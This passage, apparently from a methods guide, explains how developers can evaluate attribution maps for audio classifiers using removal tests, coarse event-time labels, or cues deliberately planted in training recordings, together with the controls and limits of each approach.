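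Anyone can construct a metric that ranks a chosen method first, by measuring how close other methods' maps are to that method's own maps. A high score is therefore only as convincing as the independent reasons for using that metric. Trivial controls can reveal a metric that rewards the wrong thing, whoever designed it.

### With only clip labels

A developer whose recordings have only whole-clip labels can't use a localisation metric, so removal tests are the best option. The developer should choose which question to answer before computing any scores. Removing the highlighted segments tests what the classifier depends on, while keeping only those segments tests what is enough for its answer. If both questions matter, the developer should report the two results separately.

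*F-Fidelity* supports removing random selections of the highlighted segments instead of all of them. This recovered the known order of noisy maps in most of its experiments, but none of them used sound. The developer should repeat the test with at least two fills, including one that the classifier met in training, and should include random scores, a map of the loudest moments and the same fixed pattern for every clip as controls. If the controls come last and the ranking holds for every fill, it is a reasonable basis for choosing a technique. If the ranking changes with the fill, the techniques are effectively tied.

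Even a stable result doesn't identify the sound that mattered, because a segment can contain both a bark and wind, and removing it removes both. The rankings could also agree and still be wrong if all the chosen fills share a bias.

### With coarse time labels

Approximate event times are useful if the classifier's task is to detect those events. Mass accuracy suits them best, measured over a region wide enough to include the whole event. The developer should compare the result with the share of the clip that the region covers and with the loudness map's score. AUC is also suitable if the times are accurate to about one segment. The developer should leave out clips that the event nearly fills, because every map does well on them.

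The labels also let the developer check the main assumption without an attribution map. The developer can silence everything outside the event to see whether the classifier still gives its answer, then silence the event to see whether the answer disappears. Clips that fail are likely to have evidence outside the event, and their number is worth reporting. This check also depends on a fill, but it doesn't favour any attribution technique.

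A good score is then evidence that a technique finds the right event. It doesn't show which part of the event the classifier used, and a wide marked region can give a blurred map a better score than a precise one. The score is also of limited use for wrong answers, because the evidence for them may lie outside every marked event. Times that only mark who is speaking don't help with labels such as an emotion or "synthetic", so the developer has to return to removal tests.

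### With full control of the data

A developer who can change the training data can add a known cue to natural recordings, as in the experiment with coughs in happy speech. Before using the cue as a mask, the developer has to confirm that the classifier relies on it, for example by comparing the classifier's accuracy on recordings with and without it. The cue should be no louder than the sounds the classifier normally uses; otherwise a loudness map will also highlight it.

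The developer can use the planted cue to rank the attribution techniques directly and to find which removal test and fill give the same ranking as the mask. Domeniconi's group used planted shapes to choose between scores in this way. The developer can then apply the selected test to ordinary recordings, which have no mask. Repeating the procedure with several cues and several trained classifiers would show whether the choice depends on a particular cue or classifier.

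This is the strongest evidence available about a technique, but it comes from a classifier that the developer altered. A technique that finds a cough may miss a faint trace of compression throughout a file, and the photograph detectors showed how much rankings can change between models trained for the same task. The developer also has to decide whether the mask should include sounds that the classifier uses only to cancel noise, and controlling the data doesn't settle that question.
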